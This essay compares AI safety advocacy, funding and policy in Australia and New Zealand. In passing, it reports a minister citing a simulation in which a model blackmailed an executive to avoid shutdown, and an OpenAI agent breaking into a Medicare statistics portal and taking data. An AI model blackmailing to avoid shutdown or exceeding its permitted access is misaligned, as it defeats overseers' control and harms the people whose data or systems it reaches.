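| Paid advocates | A team of at least four at Good Ancestors | One part-time community organiser |
| Dedicated organisations | Good Ancestors, and AISANZ, which covers both countries from Australia | A Christchurch group that AISANZ supports |
| Conferences | National forums in 2024 and 2026, and a careers conference with more than 55 people | A first conference in 2026, with 13 sign-ups when it asked for donations |
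| Government safety body | AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million over four years | None |
| Politicians | An assistant minister, two independents and a joint committee on AI | No MP seems to have made it a cause |

Good Ancestors is a charity that lobbies the Australian government on AI, pandemics and other long-term threats. Its team includes Greg Sadler, who ran the exercise in Christchurch in 2025, and Luke Freeman, who used to run the charity Giving What We Can, according to *Good Ancestor Australia again*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund. In December 2024 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended US$580,236 in grants to Good Ancestors over two years (Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*).

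Scaled to New Zealand's population, that would be about US$55,000 a year, a little over half of what AISANZ proposed to pay its director. Scaling the number of lobbyists the same way gives three quarters of a lobbyist. New Zealand has none, so population differences leave less than one full-time job of the gap in professional advocacy unexplained.

There may be no gap among ordinary members. In *AI Safety*, AISANZ's 2025 funding proposal, Kyriacos counted just over 350 people at meetups over nine months in six cities, including Auckland and Wellington. The Christchurch group alone now has that many "active members". Even if only one in six of them attends, New Zealand has about as many participants per head as Australia did.

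The forums are harder to compare because the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026* listing gives a ticket price of A$595 but no attendance figure. Australia's federal industry department sponsored the Australian forum, according to the Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*, while the Christchurch organisers had to ask strangers for travel money.

Counts of politicians who have taken up AI safety should be compared by the number of seats in parliament rather than by population, because small countries have more politicians per head. Australia's federal Parliament has 226 members and New Zealand's usually has about 120. If three Australian members have taken up AI safety, New Zealand would be expected to have one or two at the same rate, with about a one in five chance of having none.

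The Australians are also less focused on catastrophe than they might appear from the table. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, wants far more money for the institute, but the dangers she stresses are cyberattacks, scams, misinformation and harm to children's mental health (Chaney, 2026, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*). Senator David Pocock, another independent, talks about democracy, society and jobs. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, went furthest in *AI Safety Forum*, his speech to the July 2026 event. He described a simulation in which a model blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of trials to avoid being shut down, and argued that governments have to respond to risks "we cannot yet fully evidence".

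Australian politicians also have some experience questioning AI companies. In October 2026, a parliamentary committee on AI heard from American executives, including Jason Kwon of OpenAI. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, wrote in *The Guardian* that he was disappointed by the soft questions. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh himself appeared before the committee, its deputy chair demanded to know why he hadn't supplied harder ones.

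### The institute's budget per head

The Australian government gave its AI Safety Institute A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the first financial year (AAP's *AI on a budget*). To find the New Zealand equivalent:

1. A$29.9 million divided by 28 million people is A$1.07 each, or about 27 cents a year.
2. For 5.3 million people, that comes to A$5.7 million over four years.
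3. If an Australian dollar is worth NZ$1.15, this is NZ$6.5 million, or NZ$1.6 million a year.

That would pay for about eight people at the $200,000 per analyst assumed earlier. They could read overseas test results, brief ministers and perhaps check safeguards in te reo Māori, but they could not run a testing institute, because the cost of testing a model does not depend on a country's population.

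Australia's own budget is small. Britain spends A$120 million a year on its institute, about six times as much per person. Chaney, an MP, wants Australia to spend A$100 million a year on AI alone. The same spending per person in New Zealand would be about NZ$22 million, close to the $25 million that Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2020 for a unit covering all catastrophic risks. Their figure had looked extravagant by the standards of New Zealand policy.

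Late in 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about working at the institute. More than half said that funding below A$10 million a year would put them off, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The institute's funding averages about A$7.5 million a year. Charlton said the institute had still recruited people who had worked at Britain's institute and Google DeepMind, so funding below A$10 million probably deters people less than the answers implied.

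### What Australian advocates have won

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Australian Treasury for an AI safety institute, arguing that it would ease public concern and so speed up the adoption of AI (*Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, 2025). Ministers announced the institute on 25 November and planned to join the international network of such bodies (Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*). Officials may well have proposed an institute without the lobbying, because Australia had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate with other countries on safety testing.

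Advocates for a new law were less successful. Australia had been considering mandatory guardrails, and the former minister Ed Husic pushed for a standalone AI Act. AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* reported that the government's December 2025 plan rejected the Act and relied on existing legislation. In his July speech, Charlton defended this approach, in which each regulator applies the law it already enforces. At that point, Australian policy was much like New Zealand's, except that it included an institute.

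The Australian government then learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June and taken information. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced a safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) described the regulator as a response to the breach. The regulator could penalise companies that breach their security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The inquiry into the breach also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to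 prevent its model from doing harm.

In July the Australian government had expected to legislate its AI standards early in 2027. As of 6 December 2026 the frontier rules were still only a plan, so Australia did not yet have a stricter AI statute than New Zealand, despite its larger lobby. If the plan becomes law, the breach will have contributed more to that outcome than the lobby.

The advocates probably still affected what the government could do next. It plans to have the institute assess the models, which is much quicker than setting up an institute after an emergency. If the agent had entered a Health New Zealand portal instead, the National Cyber Security Centre could have investigated, but ministers would have had no institute to do regular testing.

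The breach can't explain the wider gap between the two countries, though. The institute and both forums came before the government knew about it.

### Too few people, or too few donors

New Zealand's shortage of local donors doesn't distinguish it from Australia as much as one might expect, which weakens the obvious explanation that its population is too small to fund a lobby. The largest known grants to Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, came from the United States. In its funding request on Manifund, the charity complained that Australia lacks major philanthropy, that Australian charity laws make fundraising hard, and that most international funders concentrate on the United States, or sometimes Britain and the European Union.

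A grantmaker on Manifund supported Australian policy work partly because other donors were clustered in Britain and the United States and were probably undervaluing it. The grantmaker also thought it would take fewer people to influence policy in a relatively small country. By that reasoning, policy work in New Zealand should be even better value.

A lobbyist costs about as much in Wellington as in Canberra, but Australia's economy is roughly seven times as large, so a foreign funder with money for one salary would reasonably choose Canberra. This is an inference, since no funder appears to have explained why it passed over New Zealand. It fits the record better than assuming that advocacy scales with a country's size, because a country whose proportional share would be half a lobbyist can easily have none.

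### One organisation for two countries

AISANZ serves both countries, but its stated long-term vision in 2025 was to make Australia the Southern Hemisphere's hub for AI safety. Leong's page *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, written for people in either country who want to prevent existential risk from AI, lists local groups only in Sydney and Melbourne.

AISANZ had also nearly run out of money. Yanni Kyriacos and Chris Leong ran it part-time, for a combined total of less than ten hours a week, until Kyriacos became its full-time director in May 2024. The grant for that job ran out a year later. In 2025 Kyriacos asked donors for US$121,070 to fund another 12 months, including US$96,000 for the director's salary. Without the money, AISANZ would have gone back to relying on volunteers. Coefficient Giving later provided more than $100,000 over a year and a half, according to AI Safety ANZ.

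AI safety activity roughly stayed near the Australian organisation's paid staff and grew quickly once it paid someone in New Zealand, as we would expect if the organisation's limited capacity was holding New Zealand back. Sydney got a shared office for AI safety work in March 2025, while Auckland and Wellington got casual meetups. After AISANZ began paying Emma Humphrey part-time, the Christchurch group grew from nothing to 350 members in six months.

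The evidence is imperfect, because the effective altruism summit in Christchurch had just given her a ready audience, but this explanation is still the best supported. AISANZ was short of people with paid time to organise meetups. Money for events was a smaller obstacle, since all the meetups in six cities cost US$3,600 over nine months, or less than US$70 each.

It explains the lack of organisers much better than the lack of lobbyists. AISANZ has made submissions to government inquiries, but lobbying was a small part of its work even in Australia. As a test, Kyriacos sent 21 emails asking to meet Australian politicians and got four meetings, which he took as a sign that they might be easier to reach than politicians elsewhere. Anyone could repeat the test in Wellington in an afternoon, and if four New Zealand MPs agreed to meet, poor access would not explain the lack of lobbying.

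### Nothing to make a submission on

Australian advocates have been able to respond to a series of official processes. Good Ancestors testified to a Senate committee on adopting AI, according to its job advertisement *Policy Officer*. It also ran public events to help people respond to a consultation on AI regulation, and AISANZ's marketing brought 23 people to one event and 21 to another. In April 2026 the industry department held information sessions about the new institute for unions, industry, community advocates and other groups.

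During the 2025 Australian election, tens of thousands of people used a scorecard of candidates' AI policies, according to Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. The charity then sent the new ministers a white paper and an open letter. Advocates can also organise around an election, but a scorecard is much easier to write when the parties have already had to take positions in a consultation.

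New Zealand's policy creates fewer opportunities for public submissions, because a government that doesn't propose AI rules has no draft for people to comment on. The 2019 Algorithm Charter consultation concerned government agencies' own tools, and the select committee on Laura McClure's bill sought views on sexual deepfakes, so a submission about a catastrophic risk such as engineered pandemics would have been out of place in either. If this explanation is right, advocates will organise when a relevant process opens, which is consistent with what happened in Australia. But the causation could run the other way, since politicians hold inquiries partly because people ask for them.

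The lack of a summit commitment explains less. New Zealand missed the Bletchley summit but later accepted its declaration and signed the Seoul ministerial statement on severe risks. Advocates could have cited these documents and asked the minister every six months what New Zealand had done about those risks, but there were too few advocates to do this, and there is little sign that anyone did.

### Present harms and the Treaty

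New Zealand's AI experts may have no time for catastrophic risk because they are busy with deepfakes, discrimination and the Treaty. Their focus on such issues is easy to document. RAI Platform NZ's *Our Team* lists academics from six New Zealand universities working on responsible AI, led by Andrew Lensen, whose public work has mostly been about everyday harms.

New Zealand does not seem short of experts in general. Good Ancestors, an Australian catastrophic-risk charity, polled 139 professionals, equivalent to about 26 people after adjusting for New Zealand's smaller population. More than twenty people signed Lensen's 2025 open letter calling for regulation. Answering a poll is different from signing a petition, but the comparison suggests that New Zealand has roughly its share of people who could work on catastrophic risk and that most of them chose other subjects.

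It is much less clear that concern about present harms crowded out concern about catastrophic risk. One does not seem to exclude the other in Australia, where 58 percent of respondents to Good Ancestors' poll wanted the institute to cover both, 31 percent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11 percent preferred broader harms alone. Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, also plans to work on both, with attention to the most marginalised people, according to ADM+S. Lensen himself wants a New Zealand institute that would prepare for existential risks.

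The idea that the Treaty displaces work on catastrophic risk is speculation with little evidence behind it. The main texts on Māori data sovereignty don't discuss engineered pandemics, but neither do most texts on privacy or consumer law. Even without the Treaty, a specialist in tikanga and data would be unlikely to work on biosecurity or model testing. Boyd and Wilson's appeal to guardianship suggests that people working on the Treaty and on catastrophic risk could have been allies.

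### People who left and people who prepare for disaster

Another possibility is that New Zealanders who care about catastrophic AI risk move abroad to work on it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and has long warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, grew up in Rotorua and studied at the University of Waikato. Nobody seems to have counted how many others have left, so his case doesn't show how common this is. The explanation is consistent with there being few local jobs. Manifund's *1 year lease launch New Zealand's first AI safety co-working space/events hub*, another of Humphrey's projects, mentions a lack of local jobs and several AI safety consultants working alone from home.

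Emigration may be as much a result of the gap as a cause. Australians leave for London and San Francisco too, but the institute gave some experienced people a reason to work in Australia. New Zealanders can move to Sydney and work there freely, so the new Australian jobs may draw more of them away. A survey asking New Zealanders who work on AI safety overseas whether they would have stayed for a job in Wellington at two thirds of the pay would help show how much the lack of local jobs contributed to their leaving.

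The last explanation is that New Zealand's catastrophe specialists chose to work on resilience. Boyd and Wilson made the case for addressing AI risk in 2020, before AISANZ existed, and then spent much of their time on nuclear war, pandemics and diesel supply. Although they are only two people, their choice of subject might affect the national comparison, because the unexplained gap in lobbying is less than one full-time job. If either had spent the past five years lobbying ministers about AI, New Zealand would have roughly as many advocates per person as Australia.

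That doesn't make their choice a mistake. Counting AI lobbyists also understates how much serious thought New Zealanders have given to surviving a catastrophe.

### A lasting gap or a delay

New Zealand may simply be a couple of years behind Australia. Australia held its first national forum in 2024, and New Zealand held its first conference in 2026. Sydney's shared office opened in March 2025, and Humphrey proposed one in Christchurch after organising the conference. AISANZ also saw the problem as one of delay. It told donors that without travel grants for the conference, the work would continue at a "siloed pace" for two or three years, and that the grants would save at least a year.

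Politicians have followed Australia too. In July 2026 the Australian government set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) presented the office as part of a framework for the whole economy. Within days New Zealanders were debating whether to have one, according to *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI* (Tukaki, 2026). In September Labour promised an Office of AI in the equivalent New Zealand department. Its plan, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, was probably modelled on the Australian one.

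But Labour copied the part of Australian policy that has least to do with catastrophic risk. The Australian office's first job was to speed up standards largely about data centres' power and water, and the same announcement promised protection for artists. Labour's plan had no counterpart to Australia's safety institute, which a local advocate would have asked for.

The delay reading can be tested. AISANZ hopes to hold further conferences elsewhere in New Zealand in late 2026 or early 2027. If one in Wellington or Auckland draws more people than the first, and more of them from government, interest is spreading beyond Christchurch. Humphrey asked donors to pay the first year's rent on the shared office and expected membership fees to support it within nine months. The office's accounts will therefore show whether enough people want to do this work.

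A salaried person lobbying ministers on catastrophic risk, or an MP who repeatedly asks about it, would be a better sign that the gap is closing than higher attendance, because New Zealand already does fairly well on membership. Australia's government announced an institute about 18 months after AISANZ got its first full-time director, though much else happened in between. If AISANZ's New Zealand organiser is still part-time at the end of 2028, and nobody in Wellington is paid to lobby on the subject, the gap will probably last.
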